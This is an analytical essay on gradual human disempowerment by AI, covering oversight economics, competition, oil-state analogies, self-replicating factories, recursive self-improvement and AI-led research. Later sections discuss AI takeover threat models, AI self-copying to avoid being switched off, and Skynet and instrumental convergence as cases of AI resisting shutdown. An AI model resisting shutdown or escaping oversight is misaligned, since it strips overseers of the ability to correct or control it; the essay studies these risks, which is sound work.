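Simple statistical formulas began to beat expert judgement long before modern AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that a large body of research has since found the same in some domains. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only a few studies.

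Collins has often argued for handing more decisions to AI. He still thinks institutions should capture the benefits, but he thinks competition between companies and between states could continue the process until people have no part in the decisions.

Some arithmetic shows how better predictions could push people out. Suppose a program decides insurance claims and a person checks each decision. Let e be the share of decisions the program gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the checker catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the checker spoils by changing them. If a wrong decision costs L and a check costs k, each check gains the insurer

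L × [e × c − (1 − e) × f] − k

Suppose a wrong decision costs an insurer $1,000. If the insurer's program is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a human checker catches half the errors but spoils 2 percent of the correct decisions, each check is worth $32, so the insurer would gain by paying $20 for it. If a better program is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the same checker loses the insurer $9.60 per check, even before the cost of the check itself.

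Once the checker introduces more errors than she corrects, higher stakes (a larger L) only increase the loss from keeping her. That is roughly what it would mean for human judgement to be unnecessary, and it could happen in medicine or war as well as in insurance.

But an organisation has to know e, and can easily get it wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the human judgement it was supposed to improve on.

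Average performance is also a poor guide to how a system will handle rare events. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that the system was wrong and reported the warning as a false alarm. Even if the system had an excellent record on ordinary nights, the Soviets would still have needed him on that one. It is hard to know whether a modern AI would have done better, because there is very little data from real nuclear attacks to test it on.

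General management involves more than prediction, so a program can beat experts at many separate questions and still be bad at running a small business for a year. In her January 2026 post, Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, could not yet run a vending machine profitably. She thought AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at remembering things over long projects. Several generations of models have come out since, so her example is better evidence of what management requires than of AI's current limits.

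### Whether competition removes people

The companies that build AI face this choice in their own safety work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast about global problems, Cotra points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI systems for that work. Staff slow the company down if they check everything the systems do, but if they stop checking, they give the systems the power to take over. Each company would need a way to establish that the systems' work can be trusted, and its rivals might not wait for it to find one.

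War is the clearest case, because an army that hesitates may be destroyed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects fighting to eventually become too fast for people to follow. But when Rodriguez interviewed him in October 2025, drones were still largely remote-controlled, and he thought the change would take decades. In his account, armies may remove people from decisions even if they don't want to, because each fears that an enemy will do it first.

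An organisation can also keep people in the loop after they have stopped making the decisions. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* relays a warning that an officer flooded with data will just press "accept, accept, accept". The army can then truthfully report that a human approved every strike, but her approval adds almost nothing if she has ten seconds for each target and no information except the program's recommendation.

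Competition is weaker elsewhere. A town council that makes decisions slowly will not lose its territory to a faster one. Where firms compete, a law that binds all of them can keep people in charge without putting any firm at a disadvantage. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. Such laws work less well between countries, because no government can impose one on its rivals.

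Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the market rewards firms for giving up control. A firm whose AI makes expensive mistakes loses customers and gets sued, so it has a reason to keep supervising the AI, and they expect supervision to become a growing part of human work. Their argument is convincing as long as supervisors catch more errors than they cause. If AI keeps improving and supervisors do not, avoiding mistakes becomes a reason to remove them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good AI will get and how soon.

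### How much organisations delegate now

Machines already make many small decisions. When somebody pays by card, software decides within a second whether the payment looks fraudulent, which no person could do for millions of customers. The bank still sets the rules and can replace the software. Schneier observes in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that humans and machines have long run many American public programmes together, and that AI is changing government bit by bit, mostly without the public's notice or consent.

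In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Some Swedes objected that they had not voted for a chatbot. The next month, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public contracts. Rama remained legally responsible for Diella, whereas outsiders cannot tell how often a chatbot changes a prime minister's mind. Consulting a chatbot could therefore give up more power than appointing an AI minister, even though the appointment sounds more drastic.

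*Computer says, "war"?* (2026) considers a scenario in which existing AI systems influence whether and when a state goes to war. This influence matters even if generals keep command. A program that selects which satellite pictures a minister sees, for example, shapes her choice.

These cases suggest that by 2026 organisations widely delegated small, frequent decisions, while people still formally made most of the large ones. The cases do not measure how much organisations delegate, and a count of decisions would be misleading because it ignores their importance. A bank's software makes more decisions in an hour than its board makes in a century, but the board can make much larger ones, such as selling the bank. In the obsolescence regime, human-run organisations would lose everywhere to AI-run ones, which was not yet happening.

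### Whether being needed protects people

Duvenaud told Wiblin in the podcast interview about his paper that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". History offers some support for this. In 1918, after four years in which Britain had needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament, and the soldiers would not do it, whereas machines that obeyed every order would have.

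Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them, by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay. Cotton planters in the American South needed enslaved workers badly, which is why they worked so hard to stop them leaving. People have also gained power without becoming more needed. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war to make their labour more valuable, so ideas about fairness had some influence of their own.

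Institutions protect many people whose work they don't need, and the most familiar examples are children and pensioners. No employer or army needs a four-year-old, yet most countries punish anyone who harms one and spend a great deal on educating children. Governments may see this partly as an investment in future taxpayers, but that cannot explain why they also pay for the care of people of ninety with dementia.

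But pensioners and children have other people to speak for them. Pensioners vote, often at higher rates than the young, and workers support generous pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. Parents would be furious if a government closed the schools. If nobody's work were needed, no one could rely on relatives whose work still was. The comparison with pensioners is therefore less reassuring than it first seems, although it does show that affection and law can protect people who have nothing to trade.

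Children can be protected without having influence. A well-loved child may be warm and well fed but have no say in where the family lives. Whole populations could be comfortable in the same way, and many people might accept that. They would still be disempowered under the definition used here, because they could not change the arrangement if it began to harm them.

### The evidence from oil states

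A government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens, so several writers have used such countries as a preview of a society that relies on advanced machines. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called their 2025 essays on the subject *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse" supposed to afflict countries rich in minerals. If a government can collect its income from a few oil wells or data centres, it has less reason to educate its people, keep them healthy or ask for their consent.

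The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Michael Ross. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spend freely, so people make fewer demands, and that it also pays for police and soldiers to suppress those who still make them.

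Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They chose this method because comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark is weak evidence about oil's effect, since the two differed in many ways before anyone drilled a well. On average, the countries did not become less democratic, and some of the tests pointed slightly toward more democracy.

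Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did seem to make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies from about the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, oil wealth hinders democracy when it goes directly to the rulers. The equivalent question for AI is whether its income would go to governments, a few firms or the public.

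Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one, so existing institutions can survive when a government needs less tax revenue. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them as nurses, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has been able to do without people's work entirely. The studies test what happens when a government loses one reason to listen to its people, whereas AI might remove several at once.

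Kuwait is a more troubling example. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, which can afford to employ more people than it needs, while foreigners, about two thirds of the population, do most of the work in private firms. These foreigners cannot vote even though their work is needed, and the citizens receive free health care and generous subsidies even though their work is needed less. In 2024, the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years, and the citizens kept their benefits. One country is not enough to establish how oil affects democracy, but Kuwait shows that people can lose influence without becoming poor.

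### Owners, voters and loyal advisers

Many critics of the disempowerment argument point out that people own the machines. The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far more capable than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver using a navigation program chooses fewer turns than before but still chooses the destination.

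In online discussion, some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted that lobbying and corruption waste resources and shift power, but asked why anything other than people would end up with that power. They reasoned that if AI systems obey their owners, whenever one person loses control of some computers, another person should gain it.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it gives much less reassurance to people who own nothing. If ten families owned all the computers, humans would still be in charge in the critics' sense, but eight billion people would have as little influence as if the machines had taken over.

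Duvenaud doubts that even owners would be safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests that the resources that keep one person alive might instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better. People might come to think it irresponsible to spend so much on a "legacy human". This is speculative, and it requires a large change in what people value. But property depends on other people's willingness to enforce it, and Russian landowners lost their legal claims when the Bolsheviks abolished private land ownership in 1917.

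Votes have the same weakness but could still matter a great deal. A government that does not need its citizens' labour may still need their votes to stay in office, as long as courts and soldiers will remove it if it loses. Even so, Duvenaud expects politics to become very unpleasant. If people's only income were a payment from the state, they could get richer only by campaigning for a larger one, and many would become "full-time activists" whether they liked it or not. They would have some influence, but most of it would come at the expense of other groups.

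AI could also strengthen ordinary people. Today a large company can afford far better lawyers than its tenants can. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser that understood tax law, read every bill before parliament and warned them early when they were losing power, they might be harder to push aside. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a process that nobody intends and few people notice, which is the sort of thing good advisers would point out.

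The usual reply is that taking advice is too slow. If an AI can simulate a board meeting in a few seconds, a company that waits a week for its real directors will fall behind, and a loyal AI adviser might have to tell the directors so. Suppose two shipping companies would both prefer to keep human directors, but whichever removes them first will take the other's customers. Each company's adviser faithfully recommends removing the directors, and both companies end up with a result neither wanted.

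Loyal advisers could also help the two companies agree to keep human directors. They could draft the agreement, work out how each side could verify it, and lobby for a law if it failed. People have made such agreements work for fishing quotas and some weapons, but have failed with other weapons. The critics' case is therefore strongest where rivals can make and enforce agreements, and weakest between hostile governments. AI companies can try to make advisers loyal to individual users, but that loyalty would not be enough unless users also had some way of acting together.

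### Not needed and not allowed

Someone who invests through an index fund, which buys shares in every large company, is not needed to decide how her savings are invested, and the fund will probably do better than she would. But she is still allowed to decide, and can sell her holding tomorrow to buy shares in a failing restaurant. Swiss women before 1971 were in the opposite position. They ran farms and shops, taught in schools and paid taxes, so the country needed their judgement, but they were not allowed to vote in national elections.

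Whether people are needed to make decisions depends on what would happen without them, but a law or custom can allow them to decide whether or not they are any use. According to the argument for gradual disempowerment, people who are no longer needed will eventually lose that permission too. Duvenaud gives the example of 12-year-olds, who are rarely needed as workers and rarely allowed to work. Hardly any firm would find a 12-year-old worth hiring, and in most cases the law would forbid it anyway. That law protects children, and future laws might bar human surgeons or drivers to protect patients and pedestrians. People could lose the right to make many decisions through such laws, even if there were a sensible reason for each one.

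Whether people should hand over decisions is a separate question. Forethought, a research group, has published an essay on whether the best future is one in which AI makes most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. It covers the danger that handing over decisions would lock in mistakes or let someone grab power, and whether a mixture of human and AI decision-making would be better. Even a convincing case for handing over decisions would apply only to those that people make for the sake of the result.

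In many countries, an adult who understands her condition can legally refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, even if her reasons are bad. The decision is hers because the body is hers, not because she is the best judge of surgery, so a machine with better judgment would not make her unnecessary. Choosing a husband or a religion is similar. Budgets and military campaigns are harder cases, because citizens want them to succeed and also want a say in them. A government of very capable machines could make them succeed without giving citizens that say.

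People who had lost every such entitlement might still have some power if machines depended on their physical work. In Cotra's scenario, AI systems control the world but rely on people for physical work, so power station crews could go on strike. The systems would then have good reason to treat the crews decently or to build robots to replace them.

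## Machines that copy and improve themselves

A robot that could do a power station engineer's job would still need someone to build and repair it. If other robots did that work, they would need building and repairing too. Machines could do without people only if they did every job in this chain, including building and repairing the robots that do the repairs.

An ordinary machine, such as a delivery van, depends on people in many ways. Engineers design it, and factory workers assemble it from parts made in other factories. Energy workers produce its fuel or electricity, and mechanics replace its brakes. People also give it a purpose, since it would sit unused if nobody wanted anything delivered.

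Machines can stop needing people for some tasks while still needing them for others. The space probe Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, was still sending back data more than 45 years later, running on its own power supply billions of miles from anyone who could repair it by hand. But people would have to build any replacement. To do without human manufacturing, machines would have to self-replicate, which means making working copies of themselves. They would also have to do the research that produces better machines if they were to do without human designers. Either ability can exist without the other. Bacteria copy themselves without designing anything, and an AI system might design excellent computers but still need people to build them.

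Machines get their purposes from people, at least at first, but they may not need people to keep renewing those purposes. A trading program instructed to increase a fund's value can keep buying and selling after the person who instructed it has died. A steel mill needs customers, but those customers could be robot factories.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Factories usually make things simpler than themselves, as a car plant does, but animals and plants manage to reproduce without their offspring becoming simpler. His answer appeared in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks completed after his death. The machine has four parts:

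- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds it from the parts around it
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, stored on something like a tape

The controller first has the constructor follow the description. This produces a second constructor, copier and controller, but no tape. The controller then has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. The new machine now has all four parts and can repeat the process.

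If the first machine only followed its description, its offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce. Adding the tape to the description would not help, because the tape would then have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. Copying the tape avoids this because the machine doesn't have to interpret what it copies, just as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without anyone cooking it. But a machine that only copied its tape would never build another machine.

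Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, following its instructions to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out the scheme several years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA in 1953.

The scheme also explains how copies could change over generations. If a new machine loses a finger, its offspring will still have all their fingers, because the tape has not changed. But a mistake in copying the tape passes to every later generation, as a mutation does. Most such mistakes would do nothing useful, and many would stop the machine from reproducing. A machine that understood its own tape could instead redesign its offspring by rewriting the tape.

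Von Neumann imagined his machine surrounded by ready-made parts. He admitted that this assumption left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. A real factory has to make its motors and bearings or get them from a supplier.

### How much of itself a factory can make

In the summer of 1980, a team working on a NASA study designed a factory of about 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon, mine the soil, run on sunlight, and build a second factory in about a year. Much of their work concerned closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that such a system can supply. They thought the factory could make more than 90 percent of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth, mainly light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

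Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 95 percent of the mass of each copy. If the total doubles ten times, it reaches 102,400 tonnes. Of the 102,300 tonnes added, 5 percent came from outside, which is 5,115 tonnes. In general, a factory of mass M with closure c that doubles n times needs

outside supplies = (1 − c) × M × (2^n − 1)

The first doubling needs only 5 tonnes of supplies from outside, but the tenth needs 2,560. If a rocket could bring just 5 tonnes a year, the factory could add only 100 tonnes a year, however large it became. After ten years it would weigh 1,100 tonnes instead of 102,400. A small gap in closure can therefore turn exponential growth into growth by a fixed amount each year, and whoever sends the supplies can stop it.

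Mass is a poor measure of how much the gap matters. Thousands of firms could supply the missing 5 percent if it is steel beams, but making microchips, which weigh very little, takes one of the most complicated factories ever built.

The world economy already has full closure, since it imports nothing. That shows that a large enough system can make everything it uses. But this system includes billions of people, and nobody has yet shown that robots could replace all of them.

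### Copying a program is much easier

Copying an AI system takes minutes if computers are ready to run it. This duplicates only the software, which corresponds to the instruction tape in von Neumann's model of a self-reproducing machine. Someone else has already built the computer that reads it.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI systems were getting better at many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves across the internet, but cautioned that success in controlled tests does not show they could do it under real conditions. A program that did copy itself this way might be very hard to switch off. But it would still depend on the electricians and chip makers who keep its computers running, and copying itself would bring it no closer to replacing them.

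### How quickly robot factories could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is a self-described rough research note on what would happen if AI could also do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect the change to come in three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, watching through phone cameras and telling each person what to do next. The systems would need people for manual work but hardly at all for their judgement. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple each firm's, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase total output roughly tenfold.

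In the second stage, robots replace human manual labor. A set of factories could together reproduce the whole set by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines that reproduce faster because small things are quicker to build.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than improvements in software. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots even if it had a perfect design.

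Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they added that year. If they had produced nothing but more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. The calculation leaves out wages, which are perhaps half the cost, but robots could work through the night and AI might run the factories better. They therefore estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

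For the other estimate, they imagine a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If the robot works three times as many hours and produces twice as much per hour, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price assumes that factories to build the robots already exist. New factories usually take one or two years to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. After allowing for this and for savings on human office work, they again get about a year, though they trust this method less.

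Both methods measure everything in money, which is a problem because American manufacturing includes dairies and shampoo factories that cannot be turned into chip factories just because they are worth as much. The figures also leave out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on. So the first estimate shows how fast a system of factories might grow if it already had full closure, but gives little evidence that it could reach full closure. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single kind of equipment that improves slowly could also hold back the rest.

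The main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth could then speed up, because industries usually cut their costs as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might have to double one to five times before robots become half as expensive to make, and so multiply twice as fast. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five years and three months.

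Animal reproduction can be used to estimate an upper limit on how fast machines could copy themselves. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so machines that double in days or weeks do not seem physically impossible. The energy available would limit the number of robots. If they used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there would be enough power for 100 trillion robots.

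Shortages of materials might stop the growth much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar doubt it, because shortages have never capped economic growth before. People have found substitutes, used less or dug deeper, but they had decades to do it. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years to open, which is manageable in an economy that doubles every 25 years but could be a severe problem in one that doubles every year. Robots could presumably open mines faster than people do, though Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate how much faster.

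Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, reached a similar figure using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. These tables capture some of the dependence between industries that a single ratio misses. Forethought gives his main result as a doubling about once a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair objection to both studies, because they calculate what would follow once labour was free, and robots that can do all physical work do not exist yet.

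### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Robot factories could multiply without ever improving on the first one. The best-known argument that machines would also improve themselves comes from Irving J. Good, whose 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine has already come up. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity.
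2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first one, the new machine would be better than its designer.
4. The new machine would be a better designer still, so it could repeat the step.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He said the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

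The third step is weaker than it looks, though probably not seriously so. Thousands of researchers develop a modern AI system over many years, with enormous amounts of computing power, so a machine could be cleverer than each of them and still be slower than all of them together. But a company could probably make up the difference by running thousands of copies of the machine.

A larger gap in Good's conclusion is that every machine could design a better one, as he says, without causing an explosion. If the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale, the second adds 5 points, the third adds 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly or take too long.

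*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI systems, people and computers. The argument therefore doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code. The process is recursive if the improvements from one round make the next round more productive, but not if AI systems do more of the work while research gets no faster or cheaper.

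Progress can speed up even while improvements get harder to find, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but four times as many AI researchers are available, it arrives in half the time. Progress can keep speeding up only as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

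*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls. Researchers who double efficiency from 1 to 2 add 1, but to double it again, to 4, they must add 2. Efficiency therefore keeps doubling at a steady pace only if each doubling also doubles the amount that researchers add each year, without any extra people or computers.

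The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| When efficiency doubles, the yearly addition becomes | Each doubling takes | Five doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times as large | 41 percent longer than the last | 11.2 years |
| 2 times as large | as long as the last | 5 years |
| 2.3 times as large | 13 percent less time than the last | 3.9 years |

Progress in the first row keeps slowing but never stops. In the last row, it accelerates without outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

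Efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or, more often, harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. Better algorithms also produce more able AI systems, which can help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Acceleration requires

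direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the effect of efficiency on ability is 0.8. If a 1 percent rise in ability increases research output by 0.5 percent, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress fades. If AI systems become so useful that the same rise in ability increases research output by 1 percent, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, and progress accelerates.

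The numbers can change, so an acceleration can end. Suppose training a system has two stages of 50 hours each and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage to a few seconds, training would still take 50 hours. The Decoder reports an example at Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code and human review has become the new bottleneck. Shortages of data or computing power for experiments could have the same effect.

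Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become superb at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making a program run faster, but improve much less at nursing or running a business. It would then satisfy the condition without being able to replace most people. Better AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips to improve it further. This feedback loop could relieve some bottlenecks, but it is slower because it depends on building work and electricity supply.

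### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's own research its AI system, Claude, carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index used, which rates tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", up from under 1 percent in February. At level 3, Claude does large pieces of work under close direction, and more than 90 percent of the work was at that level or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

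"Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, not that it chooses what to research. The 26 percent figure is also hard to convert into a speed. If it referred to researchers' time and that work now took no time, research would go only about 35 percent faster, unless AI also sped up the remaining work, as it probably does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two problems that Anthropic acknowledges, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems judge work that AI produced.

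According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests of ability may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

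AI models did less well in a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement had taken people about 16 hours, much of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to work on a version that was already highly optimized, and they made only small contributions.

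*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to a robot picking apples in an orchard, where the low apples are the easy improvements. Several prominent researchers have observed that AI finds only these. A robot that quickly clears the lower branches is valuable, but its early speed is a poor guide to how it will do on the rest of the harvest. METR's contest was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

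### Whether research is already accelerating by itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify their condition. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so they assume that efficiency grows in proportion to effort. The index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. For acceleration, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 percent.

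Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

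People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the true average may be well under 9 percent. But the benefit was growing over the period averaged, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort has grown at the same rate as before, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. If effort has been growing faster too, the threshold rises again. The calculation is therefore useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

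Two of the nine economists say much the same in a note for METR (2026), calling the calibration "very loose" and writing that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Specialists disagree about how likely that is. Experts surveyed in August 2025 gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. Participants at a workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also disagreed about the odds but thought the possibility serious enough to prepare for now.

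A real acceleration would reduce the need for human AI researchers first. It might also bring good robots sooner, but somebody would still have to test them, build them and build the factories to make more.

### What self-sufficient machines would need

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a population of AI systems that can survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. In an Asterisk debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she called this more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, thought that timeline "pretty unlikely".

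Such a population would need AI able to solve new problems without human help, and an industry with full closure, from the mine to the finished chip. It would not need to keep improving. Machines that could replace every worn-out part with an identical one could last for centuries without new ideas, provided nothing unfamiliar went wrong.

If people disappeared tomorrow, the machines would still have power stations, warehouses of spare parts and millions of computers. They could use these while learning to make replacements, but only until the equipment wore out. If the computers lasted ten years and the machines took fifteen to learn to make new ones, the machines would fail however clever they were.

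Chips would probably be the hardest to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, supplied by thousands of firms. Self-sufficient machines might manage with older, simpler chips if their programs could run on them, which would make closure much easier.

Some of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in people's habits. When the chipmaker Intel builds a new factory, it copies a working one in minute detail, because its engineers cannot be sure which details affect the chips. This resembles von Neumann's copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. But machines could copy a factory this way only if somebody had recorded all the details, including how an experienced technician tightens a valve.

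Repairs outside factories would also be difficult for machines. A robot on an assembly line handles the same part in the same position thousands of times a day, whereas a crew mending power lines after a flood may never see the same damage twice. People are good at such work and can use tools and buildings designed for their bodies. Purpose seems the easiest input to replace, because a program can keep pursuing an old goal and generating new tasks from it even if nobody is left to approve them.

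Machines could need far fewer people long before they needed none. Cotra suggests asking how many people a given population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow instructions. If the machines needed 100,000 people taking instructions through earpieces, they would not be self-sufficient, but almost everyone would already be unnecessary to them. A strike by the 100,000 might achieve little if the work took no special skill, because the machines could look for replacements among the other eight billion people.

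## The Terminator scenario, displacement and extinction

In *The Terminator* (1984), the machines could get by without human workers but still keep a few. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains that defence computers "trusted to run it all" decided that everybody was a threat, not just the enemy, and started a nuclear war. Automated factories then built patrol machines to hunt the survivors. The machines killed most of their prisoners in camps but kept some, including Reese, alive to load the bodies.

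*Terminator 2* (1991) gives the backstory. Computers replace the crews of American bombers, which then fly with a perfect record, and the government puts a system called Skynet in charge of strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

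The bomber crews undergo ordinary displacement. The air force chose computers because they flew better, and the pilots could presumably find other work. The war is nearly the opposite, because Skynet attacks people who still matter to it. Its operators can shut it down, and the resistance can win battles. In the first film, Skynet even sends a robot back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born, which it would have little reason to do if he were obsolete.

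### Which parts of the film the serious arguments need

In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the anonymous blogger skluug (2022) reduces the case for worrying about AI to two claims that the film shares: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These claims are a reason to pay attention, but they don't show that AI would exterminate people. A tax office is more powerful than any taxpayer and doesn't share her goals, but it doesn't try to kill her. Anyone predicting extermination also has to explain why the AI's goals would lead it to harm people and why nobody could stop it.

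Skynet's self-awareness adds little to that explanation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, treats consciousness as something that popular stories add, since a system can do great harm without it. A chess program can trap a queen without feeling anything. Some arguments do need a much weaker kind of self-awareness. A system that resists being switched off must be able to work out that it runs on computers somebody could switch off, which requires information but not feelings.

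A machine also doesn't need to hate people to be dangerous. skluug points out that Skynet shows no hatred and kills people to protect itself. AI researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can make the same means useful. A system built to cure a disease and one built to sell shoes would both benefit from more money and computing power, and neither could achieve its goal if somebody switched it off. The Sienickis add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist control, because that depends on the system and its constraints.

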